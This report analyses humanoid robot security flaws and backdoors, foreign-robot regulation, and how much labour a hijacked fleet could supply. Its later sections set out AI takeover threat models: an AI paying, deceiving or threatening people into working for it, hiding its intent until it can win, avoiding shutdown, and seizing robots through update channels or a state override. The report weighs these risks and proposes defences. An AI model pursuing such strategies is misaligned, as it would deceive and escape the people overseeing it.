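In *Cybersecurity AI*, security researchers Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined Unitree's G1 and found weak encryption. They reported that the robot sent sensor and status data abroad every five minutes without notifying its operator, which they considered a breach of EU data protection law. They also showed that an AI program on the robot could prepare attacks on other systems, including Unitree's cloud service, but not that it could carry them out.

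The same researchers described the G1's security architecture as the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. This is partly to Unitree's credit, but it also suggests other robots may be less secure. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, and the paper recommends AI-based defences of the kind it tests, so the company has an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the update service on Unitree's G1 also receives commands. Unitree therefore has a route for sending commands to the robot as well as receiving data from it. This is common for connected products, and it isn't evidence that Unitree has used the route to take over a customer's robot.

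The US government based its restrictions on foreign robots partly on three other findings, which K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises:

- In April 2025, a report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots, which gave outsiders access to the camera and full control.
- In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Unitree robots that let an attacker take over one machine and look for others nearby, so an attack might spread by itself.
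- In early 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of consumer robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

Unitree said at the end of September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for the flaws users had reported and would send them out as updates. A fix protects only the robots that install it.

The early 2026 flaw is the most relevant to controlling a whole fleet because it gave access to thousands of robots at once. They were presumably not humanoids, since hardly any humanoids were in homes at the time. Access to a robot's camera is also much less than being able to give it a new job. But a humanoid maker that connects all its robots to one service could have the same problem.

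### Rules on foreign-made robots

The United States has gone furthest in restricting foreign robots. On 28 July 2026, its telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), put foreign-made mobile robots on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC (2026), the government had determined that attackers could use the data these robots collect to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". New models on the list can't get the approval they need for import or sale.

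The definition covers humanoids and many other mobile robots, as well as control software and model weights, whether on the robot or on a server. It excludes fixed industrial arms, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. An arm and a humanoid could therefore run the same learned model under different rules.

Existing robots keep their connection to the maker. Foreign robot models that already had approval may stay on sale, and the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets them receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. The regulator had good reason to allow this, since owners would otherwise go without security fixes. The waiver is for updates that protect users and keep the robots working, but the same connection could carry a new control policy. The rule limits the number of new foreign robots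 much more than what a maker can send to the old ones.

The Department of War can exempt foreign-made robots if their maker provides details of its ownership and suppliers and a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that seven companies had received exemptions by late October, for products such as floor cleaners and factory vehicles. Neither AgiBot nor Unitree was among them. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the regulator also let Intel, for one year, change the hardware of automated vehicles already in its factories, and that this was the regulator's first such waiver for robots.

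Congress has considered narrower bans on government use. The American Security Robotics Act, a Senate bill from March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese humanoids. Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) reports that the bill would let the military and police study them only if the robots can't exchange data with China. That condition directly addresses the command link. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports that the ban on federal use would begin a year after the bill became law and would also cover contractors.

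The House of Representatives put a ban on military use into its annual defence bill (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). It passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October the House and a Senate committee still had separate versions (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the ban was not yet law.

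Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, dismissed the security concerns as groundless in Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid*. The documented flaws make that hard to accept. Matt Wyckhouse, whose company Finite State analyses the software in connected products, considers the risks real but wants the government to test the devices themselves. "Security is a property of engineering, not geography," he told IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. His company would benefit from more testing, but he is right. A US-made robot can also have a badly protected update system, and an import ban does nothing about the risk from an AI operating inside an American manufacturer.

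The European Union's rules depend more on how a product works than on where it comes from, and neither the Cyber Resilience Act (2024) nor the Machinery Regulation (2023) singles out foreign humanoids. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to protect them from unauthorised access and supply security updates, with most duties due to apply from December 2027. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires that a connection to a remote device not make a machine dangerous. It also requires machines to record changes to software that matters for safety, which might help an investigator tell when someone had altered a robot.

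China has dealt with remote updates most directly for cars. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told makers of connected cars to file software updates with the authorities before sending them out. The notice doesn't cover humanoids. Under a similar rule for robots, officials would know about an update before it reached a fleet, but they would learn little from the filing about how a new neural network would behave.

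## How much labour would a redirected fleet supply?

At the end of 2026, the humanoids in factories and warehouses could do about as much work each day as 10,500 people working one shift each, if they did their new work as well as their present work. At the best success rates that outsiders have measured on unfamiliar tasks, they would do only about 1,400 people's shifts a day, and clearing up after their failures could take more work than they did. By 2030, both numbers could be 15 times as large if sales grow as forecast.

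### The estimate

A human-shift equivalent is the work that one person does in an eight-hour shift. The number that a fleet supplies in a day is

$$L = N \times r \times v \times d \times p$$

- $N$ is the number of robots in existence.
- $r$ is the share of them that someone can reach with new instructions and move to new work.
- $v$ is their speed relative to a person, where 1 is human pace.
- $d$ is the number of eight-hour shifts that each robot works in a day.
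- $p$ is the share of attempts at the new task that succeed.

| Factor | Value for the end of 2026 | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 73,000 | Omdia's estimate of 13,000 shipments in 2025, plus Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 for 2026 | 2025 measured, 2026 assumed |
| $r$ | 18% | share of shipments that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 | share measured, its use here assumed |
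| $v$ | 0.4 | loading times at ZhaoFeng, the Chinese bearing maker | measured at one factory |
| $d$ | 2 | no long-term record | assumed |
| $p$ | 100% or 13% | as good as the old job, or the best result in RoboColosseum | 100% assumed, 13% measured |

With $p$ at 100%, the result is 73,000 × 0.18 × 0.4 × 2 = 10,512 shifts a day. With $p$ at 13%, it is 1,367.

The value of $r$ assumes that someone can redirect every factory and warehouse robot, whoever made it, and no robots elsewhere. Someone who controlled only one maker's updates could redirect fewer. AgiBot made over 43% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. If it also made 43% of those in factories and warehouses, whoever controlled its updates could redirect about 4,500 shifts a day.

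The speed comes from ZhaoFeng's robots, which take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with a skilled worker's 15. Two other sources give slightly higher values. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the job at BMW's Spartanburg plant required a robot to load three metal parts every 84 seconds. Dividing the robot's 1,250 hours of work by 30,000 cars gives one load every 150 seconds, or 56% of the required pace, though the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. All three values are for jobs the robots had trained for, and the robots would probably be slower at a new one.

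The two values of $p$ roughly represent a fleet before and after somebody prepares it for the new job. Even 13% is a generous estimate for an unprepared humanoid, because it was the best result in tests that mostly used robot arms.

Some companies say that preparation is quick. According to IIoT World, AgiBot's G2 took 36 hours to integrate into a production line, where it loads tablets into test stations with a success rate above 99.9%. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), a sales sheet, advertises that Atlas can be adapted to a customer's application in less than a day. If these claims held for every job, $p$ could rise from 13% to nearly 100% within days. But the companies chose the jobs, and the 36 hours may not include developing the policy.

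### When the robots fail

The formula treats a failed attempt as wasted time, but someone may also have to pick up the part, clear the machine or throw away damaged goods. If clearing up after a failure takes a person $f$ times as long as doing the job by hand, the net work from each attempt is

$$p - (1-p)f$$

The robot creates more work than it saves when $f$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. The table applies this to a job that takes a person 15 seconds. The last column assumes that each failure takes a minute to clear up, so $f$ is 4.

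| Success rate | Longest clear-up time at which the robot still saves work | Net jobs done per 100 attempts, at one minute per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2 seconds | −335 |
| 56% (Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes) | 19 seconds | −120 |
| 98% (ZhaoFeng's robots) | 12 minutes | 90 |

A robot with a 13% success rate would usually fail on its first attempt. The 1,400 shifts would therefore be worth having only if failures did almost no harm, as when a robot misses a box and can reach for it again. A failure that jammed a machine, by contrast, would leave it jammed until someone cleared it.

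Failures also accumulate when a product needs several steps. If ten robots each do one step and a mistake at any step ruins the product, 82% of products are usable when each step succeeds 98% of the time, but only 0.3% are when each step succeeds 56% of the time.

### Larger fleets

Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030 implies that about 1.1 million robots will be shipped from 2026 to 2030, if sales grow at a constant rate. With the other factors unchanged, these robots would supply about 158,000 shifts a day at a 100% success rate and about 21,000 at 13%.

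Some of those robots will have worn out by then. Agility assumes that a Digit lasts five years, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). If all the robots lasted that long, nearly all of the 1.1 million would still exist at the end of 2030. If they lasted only two years, the remaining 800,000 would supply 115,000 shifts at 100% success. Makers may also retire robots that still work. Figure began withdrawing all its second-generation robots after it released the third generation.

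Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week comes to 1.04 million a year. One year's production would supply about 150,000 shifts a day, or 19,500 at 13% success. If Tesla reached that rate at the end of 2027 and held it through 2030, its 3.1 million robots would supply about 450,000 shifts a day, or 58,000 at 13% success.

A share of 18% may be too low for Tesla, because Musk wants to sell the robots to companies for dangerous or repetitive work, and Tesla alone would control the updates. If 80% of the robots were in suitable jobs and within reach, one year's production would supply 666,000 shifts, or 87,000 at 13%. But Tesla hasn't said how many robots its new line has made.

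The robots will probably also improve by 2030. If half of the 1.1 million were within reach, worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, and did the new job as well as the old one, they would supply almost 1.4 million shifts, nearly nine times as many as with today's values. The increase is this large because the formula multiplies the improvements, none of which is extraordinary by itself.

### Which factor matters most

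Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors with the widest range of plausible values matter most. The table starts from the estimate of 10,500 shifts for the end of 2026 and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Shifts a day | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in existence | 54,000 | 80,500 | 7,800 to 11,600 | 1.5 |
| Share reached and moved | 5% | 37% | 2,900 to 21,600 | 7.4 |
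| Speed | 0.4 | 1 | 10,500 to 26,300 | 2.5 |
| Shifts a day | 0.9 | 3 | 4,700 to 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Success on the new task | 13% | 100% | 1,400 to 10,500 | 7.7 |

The low robot count is the number makers had shipped by September. The high count adds City News Service's figure of 18,000 Chinese shipments in 2025 to the 62,500 it expects in 2026. The low share, 5%, is the most that factory work and inspection contribute to Unitree's humanoid revenue. The high share, 37%, includes robots in shops, receptions and similar places as well as those in factories and warehouses. The low value for shifts is Figure's schedule at BMW, ten hours a day from Monday to Friday, averaged over seven days.

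The success rate and the share of robots reached have almost the same range in the table, but the success rate matters more now because it could be as low as zero, as it was for Unitree's G1 in RoboColosseum. If robots became good at new jobs, the share reached would matter most, because reaching every humanoid rather than 18% of them would raise the estimate to 58,000 shifts.

The number of robots adds the least uncertainty to the 2026 estimate because makers have already shipped most of them. The number for 2030 is much less certain, and under Smart Analytics Global's forecast, growth in the fleet accounts for the whole increase from 10,500 to 158,000 shifts.

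### A car maker and five million arms

The estimate for 2026 is roughly equal to the workforce of one big car plant, such as BMW's in Spartanburg, which has about 11,000 employees. This comparison slightly understates the robots' labour because people take weekends off. Filling 10,500 shifts seven days a week would take about 14,700 employees.

Toyota employs roughly 380,000 people worldwide. If each employee works one shift, the 2026 fleet would supply about 3% as much labour as Toyota's workforce at a 100% success rate, or 0.4% at a 13% success rate. The 2030 fleet would supply about 42% at 100% success, or 5% at 13%. If Tesla met its production target, its robots could supply more labour than Toyota's whole workforce at 100% success, either after three years of production or after one year if 80% of the robots were within reach. The 2030 fleet could also do so with several improvements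 at once.

The world's 5 million industrial robots already do far more work than any of these fleets could, so even a tiny retaskable share would matter, though most arms would need new tools or fixtures first. A fixed arm can load a part in 10 seconds, one and a half times as fast as a skilled worker. If one in every thousand industrial robots could move to a new job, keep that speed and run two shifts a day, together they would do the work of 15,000 human shifts a day, more than the humanoids in the 2026 estimate. About one in a hundred would match the 158,000 shifts in the 2030 estimate.

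### Batteries and breakdowns

The assumption of two shifts a day depends on charging as well as battery life. These figures are mostly the makers' own claims.

| Robot | Running time | Recharging | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | 1.5 hours, or a 3-minute battery swap | 30 kg, or 50 kg briefly |
| Digit v4 | up to 4 hours | no figure | 15.8 kg |
| Digit v5 | over 20 hours a day, planned | rapid charging | 22.7 kg |
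| Figure 03 | 5 hours | at least 1.15 hours | no figure |
| NEO | about 4 hours | no figure | no figure |
| Unitree G1 | about 2 hours | no figure | no figure |

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a 2.3 kWh battery and 2 kW charging power for Figure 03, which implies a charging time of about 1.15 hours. If it ran for five hours between charges, it could work about 19 hours a day, or 2.4 shifts. Without battery swaps, Atlas could work 2.2 shifts a day, but only 1.7 with heavy lifting. With a spare battery and a swap station, it could work almost continuously. The two-hour figure for the G1 comes from a second-hand source, New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Comparison Tracker (2026)*.

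Published figures for Digit's battery life conflict. In 2025, Agility Robotics gave it as up to four hours, while New Market Pitch gives eight. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, gives 16 hours on one charge for the current version and 22 for the next, but these are probably daily totals with recharging. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility wants the new robot to work more than 20 hours a day and that the first ones are due in December.

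Robots have worked much less than two shifts a day in practice. A robot working 16 hours a day would work 5,840 hours a year. Digit robots have worked over 65,000 hours in total at nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites an estimate of about 75 robots in service, which gives an average of less than 900 hours each in total. ZhaoFeng's 15 robots seem to have worked about 1,000 hours between them in a year. If every robot in the 2026 estimate worked as little as ZhaoFeng's, the total would be about 120 shifts a day. Customers may have had little use for the robots, but no public record shows a humanoid fleet working two shifts a day for months.

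Breakdowns would reduce the hours further. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is total running time divided by the number of faults. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a draft standard, sets a target of at least 1,000 hours. It counts damage to a main part as one fault, damage to an ordinary part as half a fault, and a minor problem as a fifth of a fault.

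At 1,000 hours between failures, the 13,140 robots in the 2026 estimate would have about 210 faults on each day of two-shift work. The draft assumes that faults occur at a constant average rate, so the share of robots still free of faults after $t$ hours is

$$e^{-t/1000}$$

After 30 days of two-shift work, 62% of the robots would not yet have had a fault, falling to 24% after 90 days and 6% after 180 days. With a good repair service, an owner would lose only a small part of the labour. If technicians refused to repair the robots or couldn't reach them, most of the fleet could need attention within three months, though many faults would not stop a robot completely.

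The 1,000 hours are a target, and the real value could be much lower. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW, most often in the forearm, but gives no count. Under the test plan that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association normally recommends, robots must run for a combined 1,610 hours with less than one weighted fault in total to meet the target. Figure's 1,250 hours would have been too few even with no failures. According to Interesting Engineering, no maker has published wear data covering several years, because no humanoid has been in continuous use for that long.

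City News Service reports that ZhaoFeng's robots meet the required time between failures, but it doesn't give the figure or name the standard. Under the Shanghai draft, a task that fails because of a neural network's mistake counts as a failure. A 2% failure rate would mean a failure about every half hour, so ZhaoFeng probably uses a narrower definition.

### Strength, hands and place

The formula counts a shift of moving light bins the same as a shift of lifting sacks. A 25 kg sack of cement is too heavy for either version of Digit but within Atlas's limit. Few of the robots in the 2026 estimate are Atlases, because Boston Dynamics has only just begun production and has promised all of this year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind.

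Full-size humanoids are still fairly rare. UBTECH sold 1,079 robots over 160 cm tall in 2025 and claims to lead the world in that category, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). IDC counted 1,300 full-size AgiBots, which casts doubt on the ranking, but both numbers are small. A smaller robot may be strong enough to sort parts but not to load a truck.

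Practice can improve a robot's success rate only at jobs its hands can physically do. The current hands on Agility's Digit are suited to handling plastic bins. Ticong reports that Agility's engineers have demonstrated Digit swapping one set of hands for another in the laboratory, and that the company plans to make tool changes autonomous. Until robots can do this at customers' sites, people would have to change two thousand hands to move a thousand Digits to finer work.

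The surrounding machines can also limit output. Agility says a Digit at a Schaeffler factory delivers parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them. A faster robot there would increase the nominal labour supply but not the number of clean parts.

The robots are also spread over many sites. If each site had 15, as ZhaoFeng does, the 13,140 robots in the 2026 estimate would be at almost 900 sites. Each site would supply 12 shifts a day, or fewer than two at a 13% success rate. That could help with work already going on in the building, but a project elsewhere would need trucks to bring the robots together, and chargers, parts and suitable floors at the destination.

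## Would general-purpose robots change what a misaligned AI could do?

General-purpose robots could eventually let a misaligned AI stop depending on people, which no AI could do today. They matter less for how it would gain control, because it could get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Robots would make a large difference only if there were millions of them, they did new jobs reliably, and one command could reach a large share of them. The humanoids of 2026 are far from meeting the first two conditions but closer to meeting the third.

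### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about a civilian fleet runs as follows:

1. Lasting control of the physical world needs labour, to run power stations, repair machines and build new ones.
2. Civilian robot fleets will become large.
3. New software can move those robots from their present jobs to the work that matters for control.
4. A misaligned AI could gain command of them.
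5. People could not stop the robots in time.

All five steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 33%. They probably aren't independent, though, because an AI that could take command of a fleet would also be likely to write good software for it.

### The need for labour

Any AI in control of the world would need physical labour for repairs, because chips fail and power lines come down. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR based a forecasting milestone on this need. The milestone is a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with enough chips, power plants and robots to go on copying themselves if every human died. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

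An AI that killed everyone before it could run without human labour would soon shut down too. But Cotra also thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs. So the claim that a takeover would require robot labour is conjecture.

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, about how many people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now keep the world's AI systems running. If automation reduced that to a few thousand, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher. He argues that even if machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%. Chip factories also depend on knowledge their staff have never written down.

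Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He worries about humanoids' hands, durability and repair costs, while Cotra suspects their software is the bigger problem. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. An AI that built its own factories could design its machines that way from the start.

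### People could do the work instead

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI could defeat humanity even if it started with no robots. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are about as capable as skilled people and coordinate against humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

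These copies could earn money online and recruit people with payment, lies, threats or promises of good treatment later. Their human allies would then rent servers and buy property, which would officially belong to people and so attract little suspicion. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". The AIs would gain control of robots only later, by building them there or getting unwitting manufacturers to include back doors.

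Davidson and Hadshar also begin with human workers in *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's research note on how fast physical production could grow. In their first stage, people wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and gives advice. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying the three gains gives a 12-fold increase in physical output, which they round to tenfold.

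AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, has a superintelligent AI direct construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that unskilled workers coached by phone might be an intermediate step before robots took over. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

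For an AI with enough money, hiring people would also be easier than stealing a fleet. Matching the 2026 fleet's labour would take about 14,700 employees. At 40,000 dollars a year each, the American manual wage that Forethought uses, they would cost about 590 million dollars a year. They would also be far better than any humanoid at unfamiliar work.

But people talk, refuse and change their minds. An AI could hide its purpose for a while by giving each contractor a harmless-looking part of the job, though this would get harder as the project grew, and hardest once the AI acted openly against people. A robot with suitable software would keep working. So robots would be most useful to the AI where people would refuse to help, or where it intended to have no people left.

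### How fast a robot workforce could grow

Large fleets of humanoid robots are so far only forecast. Fortune reports that Bank of America expects 1.2 million shipments in 2030. That is plausible, but even a fleet of about that size would be small compared with the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate.

Forethought expects much faster growth once AI can do all physical work. In the second stage of the growth it describes, AI-directed robots run factories that make more robots, with no human labour. Many kinds of machine would make parts for one another, so no single robot would have to copy itself. In a third, more speculative stage, production moves to microscopic machines, which could reproduce faster because they are small.

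The note gives several reasons why robots would lag behind software. Cognitive work leaves more data to train on, such as documents and screen recordings, and involves fewer practical obstacles. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the note's guess for robot technology is one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but it has to build each robot. If this is right, AI could become dangerously capable while useful robots were still scarce, and would depend on people in the meantime.

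Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for robots in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital they used. At that rate, capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. The note assumes that abundant AI labour would shorten this to a year or less.
- **From wages.** A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity could do 240,000 dollars' worth of work a year. If it cost 100,000 dollars, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, so the note raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would do the planning and design.

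The note gives its result inconsistently, as about a year in one place and a few years in another. Both methods also assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The estimates therefore cover how fast robots could multiply after developers had solved this main problem, but not when they will solve it.

Forethought claims that, other things being equal, faster robot growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. This follows if the AI needs new physical infrastructure to win, but AI 2027 suggests it might not. In that scenario, people probably lose their last chance of control in December 2027, when the AI has become a trusted adviser to the government and the military. The robot economy comes afterwards, when the United States and China set up special zones where AI plans the economy. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, ten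 times the rate Bank of America forecasts for 2030. The AI waits to kill people until 2030, when robots can replace them.

In that story, the AI needs robots before it can do without people, but it gains control once it has enough political influence. This is only one scenario, and from late 2027 onward it is, by its own account, a guess at the strategy of systems more capable than the people who wrote it.

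An existing civilian fleet would give a robot economy a head start. Suppose an AI needed 10 million robots and could double its fleet every year. Starting with the 73,000 humanoids expected by the end of 2026, it would need about seven years. Starting with the 1.1 million that makers might have shipped by 2030, it would need just over three, almost four years less. But if the fleet doubled every three months, the difference would be only about one year. The AI might gain more from factories than from robots. Kokotajlo and AI 2027 both propose converting car factories, as governments did in the Second World War.

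### Moving the robots to new work

Makers can send new software to many of their robots, but it is still conjecture that the robots could then do the work that matters. On present evidence, this is the weakest step in the argument. The best systems in RoboColosseum succeeded at most 13% of the time, on tasks far simpler than repairing a transformer.

But these results come from today's models, and the argument is about a more capable AI. If general language models keep getting better at controlling robots, retasking a fleet could become easier as the AI becomes more dangerous. A fleet that was nearly useless to a misaligned AI could then become useful without anyone replacing a robot.

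The present fleet is also in the wrong places. A robot in a Shanghai pharmacy can't help run a power station. This is a strong objection to a sudden takeover but a weaker one to a slow takeover, because an AI that managed a company could order new robots for a data centre and give a normal business reason. Factory robots may already be close to useful machinery, especially in plants that make cars, electronics or other robots.

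A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, suggested banning humanoids and similar robots, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. A full ban would prevent a lot of useful work. Restricting the robots only at power stations, chip factories and large data centres would prevent much less of it, while keeping people in the jobs that an AI most depends on them to do.

### Command, and the off switch

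Some parts of the command step are already established. Robot makers have update channels, and AI agents have broken into real companies. But nobody has shown that an AI could take over a robot fleet and keep control of it long enough to matter.

People have simple ways to fight back. Cutting the power to the chargers would stop nearly all of today's humanoids the same day. Staff could also lock the robots in, push them over or remove their batteries.

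These defences work only if people know that something is wrong. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks. He accepts that people could shut down the servers of AIs that revealed themselves too early, but thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run first. In AI 2027, the AI avoids an open coup at the end of 2027 because people could probably still shut it down.

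Switching robots off could also become a harder decision. Nobody would hesitate to shut down twenty machines in a warehouse, but a country that relied on robots to deliver food and care for patients would have to weigh a possible attack against certain disruption. If the evidence was ambiguous, officials might wait too long. People could almost certainly stop today's fleet in time. The claim that they couldn't stop a future one is conjecture, and it depends more on the AI deceiving people and on people needing the robots than on the robots themselves.

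### Weapons and military trials

An AI that wanted to kill or threaten people would have better tools than a humanoid. Armies already have missiles and armed drones, and both Karnofsky and AI 2027 describe an AI using biological weapons. An AI might win a war with stolen weapons, but it couldn't use them to maintain a power grid afterwards. A civilian fleet would matter more for that work than for the fighting.

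Armies have nevertheless begun to test humanoids. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026 for trials in supply and reconnaissance. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* reports that no humanoid had yet fired a weapon in a conflict, and that the military robots in real use have wheels, tracks or four legs. The company has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front* reports that the Marine Corps planned to train the robot to place explosives on doors.

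The trials showed that the robots needed stronger joints, more battery life and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). Foundation says the new model can carry 91 kg and learn an operation from as few as 60 demonstrations. The company planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, but production of the new model will begin only in early 2027, and in October it paid its staff late.

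Foundation's chief executive has said that humanoids could become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Foundation now focuses on logistics but doesn't rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. It says a person would always make the final decision to use force.

China has shown a motion-controlled humanoid for military tasks at an event for cadets in Nanjing. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military, a listing that restricts the department's own purchases but isn't a formal sanction (Ynetnews, *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*). When the US blocked new foreign humanoids the following month, China accused it of protectionism (Scripps News, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026).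 Each government therefore has reason to see the other's civilian robots as a possible military asset, even though the robots are not yet good at military work.

In an October 2022 open letter, six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Foundation's chief executive rejects this position and argues that Western companies shouldn't leave the field to China, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

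The pledge gives little protection against the danger described in the five-step argument. It concerns weapons, so a robot could carry supplies or repair a generator for a hostile AI without any breach of the pledge. It also depends on the company keeping control of its own software.

### When a state prepares a fleet for war

Governments have often taken over civilian equipment in wartime. Britain requisitioned dozens of merchant ships for the Falklands War in 1982, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*, which needed helicopter pads before it could sail. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property. In AI 2027, American officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to take data centres from AI companies that have fallen behind. A government could also want civilian robots, which could unload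 supplies, dig or clear rubble.

Requisitioned robots would be little use if each owner had to collect demonstrations and test a new policy first. A state expecting a war would therefore have reason to prepare. It might keep a register of robots, require makers to support a common command system, store tested policies for emergency jobs, and ensure that official orders override the owner's.

Each of these preparations would also remove an obstacle for an AI. The register would show where the robots were. With a common command system, the AI would no longer have to break into several companies. The stored policies would supply the skills the robots lacked, and the override would stop owners from refusing an order. An AI that got into the mobilisation system could use all of this at once, and its orders would look official. Digi24 describes a similar danger for military robots, which an enemy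 could turn against their makers by hacking the fleet's software.

An arms race would make this worse, because each side would have less time to test its system and more reason to keep it secret. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and American commanders put aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions.

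A state could reduce the risk by requiring someone at each site to turn a physical key before the robots accepted emergency orders. This would slow mobilisation, perhaps by hours, which a government at war might resent, but it would also give people time to notice a false order. The keys would be much easier to require before a fleet reached millions of robots than to add afterwards.

### At what point the argument would begin to hold

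The number of robots an AI would need depends on how many people it had to replace and how much work each robot could do. With today's values for the share of the fleet an AI could reach, robot speed and working hours, the world's humanoids would add an average of 0.144 human shifts a day each, even if they did the new job as well as the old one. If an AI could reach half the fleet, and those robots worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, the average across the whole fleet would be 1.25 shifts.

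| Labour to replace, in shifts a day | Humanoids needed, today's values | Humanoids needed, improved values |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 million | 6.9 million | 800,000 |
| 10 million | 69 million | 8 million |

The bottom row is at the low end of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs today. On these numbers, a fleet of roughly 10 million good robots or 70 million poor ones would begin to make an AI independent of people. Even Bank of America's forecast adds up to only 2.4 million robots by the end of 2030.

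The robots would also have to be good at new work. If clearing up a failure takes four times as long as the job itself, a robot has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be any help. Long chains of work probably need a success rate of 98% or better at each step. The robots would have to reach that level within days of a change of job, and the jobs would have to include repairing power equipment and other robots, but no public test has shown robots coming near this.

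The improved values also assume that one command reaches half of all humanoids. That could happen if one maker dominated the market, if several makers ran the same remote model, or if a government built a common override. AgiBot already accounts for over 43% of recent shipments, close to half, though many of its robots are in theme parks and showrooms. Control could therefore become dangerously centralized long before the robots' numbers or skill reach dangerous levels.

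The top row of the table could become important sooner. If ordinary automation took over most of the work in mines, chip factories and power stations, an AI might need only 10,000 more workers, and 8,000 capable humanoids in the right places could replace them. The size of a dangerous humanoid fleet therefore depends partly on other kinds of automation. Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people AI production still needs and to track that number as it falls.
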